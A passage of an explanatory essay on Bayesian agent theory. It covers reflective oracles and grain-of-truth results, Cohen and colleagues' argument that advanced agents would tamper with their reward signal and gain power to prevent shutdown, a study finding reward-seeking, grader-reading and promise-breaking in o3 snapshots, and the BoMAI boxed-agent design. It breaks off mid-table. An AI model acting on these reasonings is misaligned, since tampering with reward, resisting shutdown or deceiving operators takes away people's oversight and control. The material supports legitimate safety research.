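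So no single machine is best for every purpose. But these results all require exact percept probabilities, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate versions for later work. A practical test world would have to be approximate, and its small errors could build up over a long run.

### What an agent has to keep track of

Rosas and colleagues show what a good predictor could use. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a successful agent must have. Richens and colleagues had answered a version of this question for agents that see the full state of the world. Nayebi's theorems also cover agents that see only part of it, choose partly at random, and do well on average without being good at every goal.

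In these theorems, a test consists of a series of actions and a statement about the observations that will follow. The agent bets on whether the statement will be true. Its regret is how far its chance of winning falls below the best possible chance, as a fraction of that best chance.

Suppose the robot has just shuffled and seen red, and the test is whether moving the top card will reveal black. The probability is 2/3, so always betting yes wins two times in three. If the robot bets no with probability $w$, its chance of winning falls to $2/3 - w/3$, and its regret is $w/2$. In general, if the true probability differs from 1/2 by $m$,

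$$\text{regret} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent with low average regret can therefore seldom bet the wrong way on tests whose outcomes are far from even.

This means that a robot must remember more than the latest card to bet well. Suppose it has seen red, black and black since the last shuffle, moving the top card each time. The next card must be red. If it has seen red, red and black, the next card must be black. Both histories end in black, so a robot that remembers only the latest card has to bet the same way after both, and its average regret over the two is 1/2 however it bets.

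Nayebi calls the list of probabilities for all the tests the predictive state. Simple bets don't fully reveal it, since an agent makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. To measure the probability itself, one can offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeat the offer with different lotteries. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error of the resulting estimate is at most

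$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

Ten lotteries and zero regret give a typical error of at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15.

These theorems don't imply that the agent simulates anything in detail. The predictive state contains probabilities of observations, and the 11-row table supplies all of those for the deck. An agent could also supply them by storing its whole history and working out each probability when someone offered a bet. Nayebi notes that different hidden worlds can produce identical observations, so even perfect performance can't show which of them an agent represents, if any.

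The tests also determine which distinctions the agent has to make. If every bet is about colour, the robot doesn't have to represent suits or numbers. An agent trained for one narrow job faces few tests, so it may keep only a small predictive state. The theorems describe what an agent must distinguish to pass a given set of tests, which is a weaker claim than the word "world-model" might suggest.

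### Running every rival

A universal agent can't begin with one small machine, because it doesn't know which world it is in. The methods for shrinking a machine start from one that already gives the right probabilities, which the agent is still trying to learn.

If the shortest program for the true world is 100 bits long, there may be as many as $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, other programs of the same length with equal initial weight. To compute the mixture exactly, the agent has to run each of them on the whole history. Evidence rules out some of the programs, but only after the agent has run them. When it plans, the agent has to run the remaining programs again on every branch of the look-ahead tree.

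A single program can also require a great deal of computation. The shortest program for a robot's camera images might consist of the laws of physics, a simple starting state and directions for finding the robot. It would compute the history of a universe to predict a few thousand pixels. Nobody knows whether the shortest program is like this, but if it is, its long running time would reduce its weight under the speed prior without affecting its likelihood or its weight under the simplicity prior.

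### A model that has to include itself

An agent that is part of its world faces a stricter limit. Suppose its computer has $n$ bits of memory and the whole world, including the computer, has $N > n$ bits of state. Each of the memory's $2^n$ possible settings can represent only one of the world's $2^N$ possible states, so at least half of those states have no exact representation. The agent therefore cannot hold a complete, up-to-date model of a world that contains the model.

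Speed is a problem as well. To simulate the next second in full, the computer would have to simulate itself simulating that second, and finish before the second was over.

These arguments don't rule out all self-knowledge. A standard theorem of computability theory shows that a program can contain a complete description of its own code. An agent can also predict many things about itself without simulating itself in detail. For example, a robot can use the rate at which its battery drains to predict when it will stop, without representing the memory that stores the prediction.

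An agent with unlimited memory can still fail to predict its own choices. If a program uses a predictor to find which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produces the other one, any definite prediction will be wrong.

The usual theory avoids the problem by placing the agent outside its environment, which Meulemans and colleagues call "decoupled agency". This assumption becomes hard to defend when the environment contains other agents of the same kind, because each agent is part of the world the others are trying to predict.

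### The grain-of-truth problem

The bound on the mixture's excess loss requires the true world to be in the model class with positive weight. When the agent plays a game against an opponent, the true world includes the opponent's policy. If the opponent is also a Bayesian planner, the class has to contain that planner's policy.

Suppose each player's class contains every computable policy for the other. The mixture over that class isn't computable, and in general neither is the best response to it. So if both players follow their best responses, each player's policy is missing from the other's class. This happens when two AIXIs play each other. A smaller class doesn't necessarily help, because planning against a mixture of its policies may produce a policy outside the class.

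Finding a class that contains the best responses to beliefs about itself is called the grain-of-truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer. They showed that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

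*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of policies that works for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player more reward in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, which may never come, or until either player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives to these policies, the best response is also in the class. For example, if the opponent will probably start defecting in round 20, it may be best to start in round 19.

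Such a class is far too narrow for a general agent, and several impossibility theorems suggested that rich classes might not exist. John Nachbar proved that in a broad range of repeated games, no class can meet all of four natural-looking conditions. One condition is roughly that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that always picks an action the randomised one might have picked. The solution drops this condition.

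### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Kim and Lee also use, to solve the problem for a class that includes every computable environment. Leike gives the same result in his thesis, and Wyeth and colleagues later extended it and repaired some of the arguments.

A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, on a given input, will produce a given output with probability above $p$. The program being asked about may also query the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return either answer at random.

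The random answers deal with the contrary program described above. Suppose the program asks whether its chance of producing output 1 exceeds 1/2, then produces 2 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would make the chance 0, and a definite no would make it 1, so both would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the chance is exactly 1/2, and then a random answer is allowed. (Some programs never produce an output. For these, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.)

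Now take the class of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It contains every computable policy, along with a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy in the class. It also contains best responses to that mixture. To choose between two actions with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, each between 0 and 1, a player can construct a program that produces output 1 with probability

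$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V_1 - V_2 + 1)$$

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if action 1 is better and no if action 2 is better. In a tie the oracle may choose at random, which does no harm because the two actions are equally good.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both need to randomise, but a Bayesian planner has a reason to randomise only if both sides look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding a small random real number to each reward makes exact ties almost never happen, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary real numbers fall outside their class, and that the oracle has enough influence over the mixture to make the two values equal.

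They prove that Bayesian players with this class come close to a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. When the players don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, the theorem requires Thompson sampling. The probability that each player's policy is within any chosen margin of a best response then tends to 1. Thompson sampling carries the exploration risks described earlier.

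The solution is not computable. A program can approximate some reflective oracles, as it can Solomonoff's predictions, but there is no general way to tell when to stop. All the players must also use the same oracle. There are many reflective oracles, which resolve ties and unfinished programs differently, and Wyeth and colleagues admit that it is hard to justify assuming that separate agents share one. They speculate that members of a common culture might have something similar. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that uses the same oracle to predict itself and its environment.

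The result shows that consistent mutual prediction is mathematically possible, which the earlier impossibility theorems had put in doubt, but it doesn't show how two actual computers could achieve it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each hypothesis in their framework describes a whole universe, including the agent's own policy.

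When the hypotheses disagree about the agent's policy, the probabilities they give to the agent's actions no longer cancel in Bayes' rule, so the agent's own choices become evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own expects to get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the copy does. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The second agent follows evidential decision theory, and the first follows the usual alternative, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

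The simplicity prior encourages the evidential reasoning. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, adding a second identical agent lengthens the description of the universe by only a few bits, while adding an unrelated agent may lengthen it by another 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues show that the prior therefore gives extra weight to universes in which the agents resemble each other.

An agent with an exact copy can rightly treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's, because the two choices are correlated. The program in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example was wrong to treat its own choice as evidence because it interpreted that choice with a model of an expert's. The method therefore depends on how accurate the agent's hypotheses are about how its choices come about. These hypotheses are hard to test, since the agent rarely sees what a similar agent would have done after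 a different choice.

The framework still relies on reflective oracles to ensure that the class contains the true universe, so it is uncomputable, as they are. It also stops using the ordinary Nash equilibrium to describe where play ends up, because players' choices are independent in that equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a useful idealisation of AI systems built on large pretrained networks, which also predict actions and percepts together. Those networks are finite and have no oracle, so the proof does not guarantee that they can represent a world containing other systems like them.

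## Two accounts of where reward comes from that fit the same past

The three programs for the deck of cards made the same predictions after every possible history, so the robot could use any of them. Other world-models agree about what has happened so far but differ about what an untried action would bring. If they differ about the cause of reward, the choice between them can change the agent's plans completely. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may reach a conclusion about the cause of its reward that gives it a reason to take control of that reward.

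### A box and a camera

In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. Someone points a camera at the box, and a program reads the digits in the picture and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions change the number.

Nobody can measure how good the world is. An agent that maximised an economic statistic might do harm because the statistic leaves out much of what people care about. The magic box measures the world's goodness correctly by definition, so the trouble in the example doesn't come from a badly chosen goal.

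An agent has to learn how well it is doing through some physical process, such as a camera, a data feed or a person at a keyboard, unless its designers can program it to follow a verbal instruction like "make the world better". In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says he knows of no convincing way to turn a sentence into a program that chooses actions to carry out its intended meaning, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

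After some experience, the agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways.

- In the distal model, reward is the number that the box displays.
- In the proximal model, reward is the number that the camera sees.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. Other proximal models place the source of reward even closer. In one, reward is the number that travels down the wire from the camera, and in another it is the number in a particular memory cell.

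### Equal likelihoods until something comes between them

Suppose the box displays its number to two decimal places, so there are 101 possible rewards. Each model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the reward it predicts and 0.0001 to each of the other 100. The agent starts with a weight of 0.8 on the distal model and 0.2 on the proximal model, and the two models predict observations equally well.

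For 1,000 steps, nothing comes between the box and the camera. The models expect the same reward at each step, and that reward arrives. Both likelihoods are therefore $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.000043, and the distal model's posterior weight is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.000043}{0.8 \times 0.000043 + 0.2 \times 0.000043} = 0.8.$$

The likelihood cancels, so the weights are still the prior weights. A million more steps of the same kind would not change them.

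Suppose the box has shown 0.30 for an hour and both models predict that it will stay there. The agent holds a piece of paper with "1.00" on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.30, and the proximal model predicts 1.00. The agent receives its reward through the camera, so the reward is 1.00. The proximal model gave that reward a probability of 0.99 and the distal model gave it 0.0001, so the odds shift toward the proximal model by a factor of 9,900.

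| Stage | Distal model | Proximal model | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 for the distal model |
| After 1,000 ordinary steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 for the distal model |
| After one test | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2,475 to 1 for the proximal model |
| After two tests | 0.00000004 | 0.99999996 | about 24.5 million to 1 for the proximal model |

No honest test could have had a different result, because the designers' equipment sets the reward by what the camera sees. The agent can make the reward differ from the box's number, but never from what the equipment delivers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make the point more generally. If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world has satisfied them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

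Someone could add an exception to the distal model, so that reward is the number on the box unless paper covers the camera, in which case it is the number on the paper. This version fits the test as well as the proximal model does. But it needs more exceptions for a screen and a mirror, and each one lowers its prior weight, because the prior favors simplicity. It is also no safer, since it too predicts a reward of 1 for holding up the paper.

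### Whether the agent would run the test

Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would interfere with the camera rests on four assumptions.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth having.
3. Its prior does not favour the distal model overwhelmingly.
4. It can run a test at little cost.

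Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To score well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what might earn reward, and the rest to collect it. People do this too, drawing on earlier games to guess, for instance, that a shiny yellow disc is a coin. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that has to learn new tasks as it goes, but weaker for a program that does one narrow job, because training can produce a policy that does the job well without reasoning about where reward comes from.

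The other three assumptions depend on one another, as a simple calculation can show. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.7 per step. Preparing the paper takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is true, the paper then earns 1 per step for the rest of the agent's horizon. If the distal model is true, the agent sees no improvement, takes the paper down and goes back to work. With $T$ steps left and a weight of $q$ on the proximal model, the expected gain from testing is

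$$0.3\,q\,(T-1) - 0.7.$$

When $q$ is 0.2, the test is worthwhile if the agent has at least 13 steps left. If the proximal model takes more bits to describe than the distal one, the simplicity prior lowers $q$, and the agent needs more steps left for the test to be worthwhile.

| Extra bits for the proximal model | Prior weight of the proximal model | Steps needed to justify a test | Time at one step per second |
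|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 13 | 13 seconds |
| 10 | about 0.001 | about 2,400 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | about 0.000000001 | about 2.5 billion | 79 years |

The calculation assumes that nobody removes the paper. It shows that the prior has to favour the distal model very strongly to deter an agent that plans far ahead from running the test, but an agent that counts only its next five rewards wouldn't run it even with a weight of 0.2 on the proximal model.

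It also assumes that the agent plans with the whole mixture. An agent that follows only its most probable model would assign no value to a test, though it might still discover the truth by accident. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would also skip the test and keep working as long as its set of models included the distal one, because the test wastes a step in that model. Cohen cites his own design as proof that the planning assumption can fail, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless someone tries to prevent this.

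### When the prior settles the question

The strongest reason to doubt the argument is that a prior might rule out the proximal model in practice. Cohen agrees that this happens in chess. "Reward comes from winning" is a short rule, while the proximal model has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and issues a reward when it registers a win. The extra length could easily exceed 30 bits. It would also be hard for a chess program to test the proximal model, since it would have to use pawn moves to interfere with the computer or influence the people watching.

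An agent that works in the outside world needs to understand cameras and computers anyway. Once its world-models describe them, adding that reward depends on the camera takes few extra bits. The proximal model may even be shorter than the distal one. If the camera's picture is part of the agent's observation, the proximal model can compute the reward from a picture it already has to predict, while the distal model also has to specify the box as the object that matters.

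Designers could try to teach the agent the difference by holding paper in front of the camera and pressing a button that means "this reward is wrong". Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal model would also fit this evidence, because reward could be the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. The distal model stays the same length, so the button shifts the prior slightly towards it. If designers could add enough independent complications, the agent might never consider the proximal model worth testing. Cohen would like to see research on whether this could work. Each complication would have to lengthen the proximal model by several bits, but an agent that understood the pattern might describe them all with one short rule.

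Cohen has said that an important question is how natural an intended goal is compared with a goal such as "do whatever maximises reward". The answer depends on the agent's prior and its surroundings. The assumption about the prior may therefore hold for some agents but not others, so designers need to check it case by case.

### Why the proximal model gives a reason to interfere

An agent that has adopted the proximal model ranks its plans by the number the camera will record. Improving the world still raises that number, but only as high as the box's number can go, whereas putting a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera can raise it to 1 immediately.

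Whether the paper is the better plan depends on how likely people are to notice it and switch the agent off, which ends all reward. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and honest work earns 0.7 per step. If the chance of being switched off is 1 percent per step, the paper earns about 99 in total and honest work earns 700, so the agent works. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the paper earns about 952, so the agent uses the paper. The two plans earn the same when the chance is about 0.08 percent.

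A weak agent may therefore behave well even though it has adopted the proximal model. Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would interfere with its reward, because people would shut it down. An agent that can make a shutdown less likely has a reason to do that before it interferes, and this incentive is the argument's link between the piece of paper and a struggle for power.

That step also assumes that some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over the reporting process, and that an advanced agent would find it. It further assumes that a much more capable agent usually beats a less capable one in a contest it can win. Cohen and Hutter describe the result in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. The agent can always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and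 people, so it competes with us for energy we need to grow food. Even if the agent is already very likely to receive full reward, lowering the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million raises its expected reward.

These two assumptions have less support than the ones about learning. They concern what an agent could achieve against human opposition, which probability theory alone can't settle. If they are false, the agent may still want control of the camera but have no good way to get it.

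The interviewers on Hear This Idea asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own memory so that it always recorded a full reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people could switch the computer off the next day, so an agent that valued long-term reward would still want to stop them.

Another proposal is to use other AI agents as guards. Cohen replies that guards that also plan using proximal models would have no reason to refuse an advanced agent's offer of full reward forever. This objection applies only to such guards, since a guard that imitates people, or that counts only its next few rewards, would have little reason to accept.

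An agent that was certain of the distal model, by contrast, would have to make the world better to maximise the number on the box. It might still seek power, but it would use that power for the intended goal. If reward instead came from a person's report of how satisfied they were, an agent with the distal model would have a reason not to take over the world, because the person might hate it.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

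The Bayesian agent in this theory chooses the plan with the most predicted reward. Many trained systems don't choose actions this way. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes a basic form of reinforcement learning in which a program acts for several episodes, a separate function scores the actions, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The program never receives the score. The essay compares this to breeding dogs to sit on command without ever giving them a biscuit.

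On this view, reward selects behaviour without becoming a goal. The essay's evidence is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained program ignored it and kept going right. Training had rewarded moving towards the coin and moving right equally, and the program had learned to move right.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes a similar argument about a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which is probably something about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button. Turner suggests that a program would most directly become a reward optimiser if it already made some decisions for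 the sake of reward and training strengthened that tendency.

The objection is correct about many programs, but not all. As commenters on *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* pointed out, a program that plans with a learned model does use reward when it evaluates imagined futures, and some programs take reward as an input. Other programs fall between these cases because they judge plans with a learned value function, which estimates future reward. *Reward Function Design* notes that training makes this function approximate the true reward, but that the two differ in unfamiliar situations. Holding paper in front of a camera for the first time is unfamiliar, so the function could badly underrate or overrate that plan.

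One of Cohen's two replies is that the word "reward" causes confusion. An agent that learns its task as it goes must treat some observations as evidence about what it should do. These could be the score on the screen in a video game, or a user telling a chatbot "perfect, that's great". The agent can interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them reward, for example by controlling what the chatbot's microphone picks up. When a critic says that a program just wants to win at chess, Cohen would say that the program is convinced reward comes from winning. He prefers his wording because it draws attention to the strong prior that this conviction requires.

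Cohen's other reply is that an agent that isn't trying to maximise reward is unlikely to do so far better than any person can. He regards the CoinRun program as limited in ability. A more capable agent that found the coin on the left would try one explanation of its past reward, see what happened and update. But he acknowledges that it can do this only if it still receives reward after training, and in some of these experiments the program probably did not.

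The first reply is stronger. It shows that an agent can have a reason to interfere even if it has no concept of reward, as long as it learns its goal from signals it could control. It doesn't show that training will usually produce such an agent. The second reply relies on a level of ability that Cohen expects an agent to reach only by deliberately pursuing reward.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since natural selection favours people who leave many descendants and few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on lives people have already lived. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a world-model can test a policy in simulated situations and correct the policy before those situations occur, as programs in the Dreamer series do. This difference is real, but it helps only as far as the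 world-model correctly predicts reward in situations nobody has met.

### Testing language models for reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI look for this disposition in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. A language model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers tell the two apart by changing what the language model believes about the grader.

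1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the language model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

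They don't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the language model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. They include an opposing authority because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing. In early trials without this authority, the method failed to identify whom a model was trying to please.

Many of the tests use matters of style, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. Let $p$ be how often the copy that learned "the grader prefers double marks, the other authority single" uses double marks, and let $q$ be how often the copy that learned the reverse does so. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds:

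$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive result means the language model's behavior favors the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had been trained to please.

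They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader in conflicts involving it as training went on. The measure changed comparatively little for conflicts between two other authorities.

One test made the language model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

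| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The change in the late snapshot is hard to explain as a fixed habit, because the two copies had the same training history until the researchers gave them different documents. Those documents described what the authorities preferred but didn't show any AI system acting on it. The late snapshot seems to have represented the grader's preferences and used them to choose. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* therefore goes too far in calling it obvious that a trained model's goal will never be to get more reward, since at least some training moves a language model toward that goal.

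Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests strengthened its tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained version.

The results have important limits. The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so they may behave differently from the released product. The tests covered coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. In some environments the language models rarely recalled the beliefs the documents were meant to instil, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority. The measure also doesn't distinguish a language model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a way to protect some other goal.

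The main limit of this evidence for the box-and-camera argument is that following a grader's preferences is different from interfering with the grader. A language model that breaks a promise to please the grader has not interfered with the process that reports its score. Højmark and colleagues give some closer evidence. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 snapshots looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples. They also cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation was helping the model earn reward, but neither result shows an agent testing whether its reward follows the box or the camera.

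### Designs that remove the reason to interfere

A designer can try to build an agent that violates one of the argument's assumptions. If the agent's horizon is very short, as with the five-step agent, testing isn't worth the time it takes. But the horizon has to be short in practice as well as in the design. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximises its reward until a clock shows that an hour has passed. If it could break the clock in an hour and a half, it might start planning for a much longer future.

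Imitation is another way to avoid the issue, because an agent that only predicts what a person would do next has no reward to maximise. Cohen prefers this option, though it leaves little hope of doing better than people. Quantilisation is a compromise in which the agent imitates a person but chooses only from the best share $s$ of what the person might do, ranked by predicted reward. If the person would take some action with probability $p$, the agent takes it with probability at most $p/s$. With $s$ at 0.1, if the person had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the agent's chance would be at most one in 100,000.

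With $s$ at one in a trillion, the limit gives no protection against that disaster, because $p/s$ is far above 1. Cohen points out that this matters even if no person would cause the disaster. An imitator that isn't certain what people do may give a probability of one in a million to actions no person would take. The agent can then choose freely among those actions, which makes it an ordinary maximiser.

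Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the reward signal with observations of people. The agent assumes that their actions serve some goal, infers the goal and pursues it. The same ambiguity arises because the agent observes the actions through a recording device. In the distal model, people act to bring about things they value. In the proximal model, they act so that the device will record human-like actions, and an agent that believed this would try to control the device. Cohen thinks a prior is somewhat more likely to assign the proximal model a negligible probability here, since it gives such an odd account of why people act.

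*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) changes how the agent scores its plans. The paper distinguishes between tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into reward, and tampering with the information that function receives. To address the first, the agent scores every imagined future with its current reward function. Rewriting the function would not raise a plan's score, so the agent gains nothing directly from it. But the agent may have a reason to stop its designers from correcting the function, because with a different function it would later pursue different things.

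One defense against tampering with information is for the agent to apply its reward function to its estimate of the world's state instead of to the sensor's reading. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the agent considers holding up the paper. An agent that scores plans by the camera's reading gives this plan a 1, but an agent that scores them by its estimate of the box's number gives it a 0.7, because it predicts that the paper won't change that number. The second agent would give a higher score to a plan that raised the box's number to 0.8.

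This design would solve the problem in the example, but it needs a reward function that refers to the box, which the Bayesian agent lacks. The designers would have to find the box among the agent's learned concepts and attach the function to it. If they instead let the agent learn the function from past rewards, "the number on the box" and "the number the camera sees" would fit those rewards equally well, so the choice between them would again depend on the prior.

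## A prior that penalises simulating the outside world

When two accounts of reward fit the past equally well, the prior alone determines their relative weight, so a designer can try to find a prior that favours the safe account. Cohen and colleagues did this for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the episodic agent with a human mentor described earlier.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its actions are messages on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for every remaining step to 0. BoMAI tries to maximise reward within the current episode only, and it plans with whichever world-model is most probable when the episode starts. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all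 of the episode's rewards are fixed. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to BoMAI, provided the room really is sealed.

### A reward that someone could change later

That argument is about the real world, but BoMAI plans with a world-model that may differ from the real world. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell. Suppose BoMAI's messages could persuade the operator to leave the room and start a process that eventually changes the numbers in those cells. In one world-model, reward is the number the operator gives, so this plan earns nothing. In another, reward is the number the computer stores, so the plan could earn the maximum for every step of the episode.

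If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models can be equally accurate about the past, as with the box and the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may behave badly even when a diagram of the true causes shows no reason for it to.

### What makes a world-model benign

To identify the safe model, we need a way to compare a model's output with things in the world. A world-model may be an opaque program with no part labelled "operator" or "memory cell", so Cohen and colleagues define the comparison by behaviour.

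A real-world feature $F$ is a rule that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. It may leave some states without a number, but it must give one at least once between any two consecutive actions. "The reward the operator has typed since the last action" is an example. A world-model $\nu$ models $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions $\alpha$, every step $j$ of every episode $i$ and every number $x$,

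$$P(F_{i,j} = x \mid \alpha) = \nu(r_{i,j} = x \mid \alpha).$$

The left side is the real probability that the feature has the value $x$ after those actions, and the right side is the model's probability of a reward of $x$. If the two sides are always equal, a plan that maximises reward in the model also maximises $F$ in the real world.

A world-model is benign if it models some feature $F$ whose value in episode $i$ does not depend on anything in the outside world that the actions of episode $i$ affected. The number the operator types is such a feature. It may depend on what the operator read in the newspaper that morning, or on the outside effects of earlier episodes, but not on outside effects of the current one. The number in the memory cell next week does not qualify, because BoMAI's messages could affect it through what the operator does after leaving.

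An agent whose model is "benign" in this narrow sense may still deceive the operator, because a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one.

The definition also needs to limit what counts as a feature. The computer in the room can keep a record of every message BoMAI has displayed. Someone could use that record to define a feature as "the number that the memory cell would end up with after these messages", with random noise in the room used in place of chance events outside. This feature depends on nothing outside the room, yet the way to maximise it is to tamper with the memory. Under a literal reading of the definition, the dangerous model would therefore count as benign. The intended meaning is clear enough, but how much the theorem tells us depends on the rule that excludes such features.

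### Two kinds of memory

The prior penalises a model for calculating what will happen in the outside world before it outputs a reward. Cohen and colleagues start with the kind of Turing machine described earlier, which reads actions and random bits and writes percepts. They give it two work tapes, one with a fixed number of cells, $\ell$, and one with unlimited cells. The machine alternates between two phases.

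- During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards. It can use the bounded tape freely but can't move along the unbounded one.
- Between episodes, it can use the unbounded tape for as long as it likes, but it can't write any observations or rewards.

A model in which reward comes from the operator fits this arrangement well. Before an episode, it copies a description of the room and the operator onto the bounded tape. During the episode, it updates only that description. When the episode ends, it returns to the unbounded tape and computes what the operator did after leaving, what else happened outside in the meantime, and who will enter the room next. Pausing its simulation of the outside world during an episode does not make its predictions worse, because nothing outside can affect the sealed room until the door opens.

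The model in which reward is the stored number has to write the reward for each step before the episode ends, but that reward depends on what somebody may do to the memory cell afterwards. The model therefore has to simulate the operator's departure, the tampering and the result while it is limited to the bounded tape. This takes tape cells for the room and more for the part of the outside world that is relevant to the tampering.

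The prior gives each extra cell on the bounded tape a fixed penalty:

$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The weight also depends on which Turing machine the model uses, in a way that the 2020 paper leaves open. Memory between episodes is free, so the class can still contain a true model of an enormous world.

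### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the operator model needs 1,000 cells and the stored-reward model needs 1,010. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the two are otherwise equal, the operator model is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable because it needs ten fewer cells. The odds stay the same as long as nobody tampers with the memory.

A planner that used the whole mixture would give the stored-reward model a weight of about 1 in 1,000 and might still decide that tampering is worth trying. BoMAI uses only the most probable model, so it ignores the stored-reward model whenever another model is even slightly more probable. But the stored-reward model might have a simpler machine, in which case the part of the prior that depends on the machine would favour it. The table shows what happens if that part favours it by $2^{20}$ (about a million) to 1.

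| $\beta$ | Odds from the ten cells alone | Odds after the million-to-one advantage |
|---|---|---|
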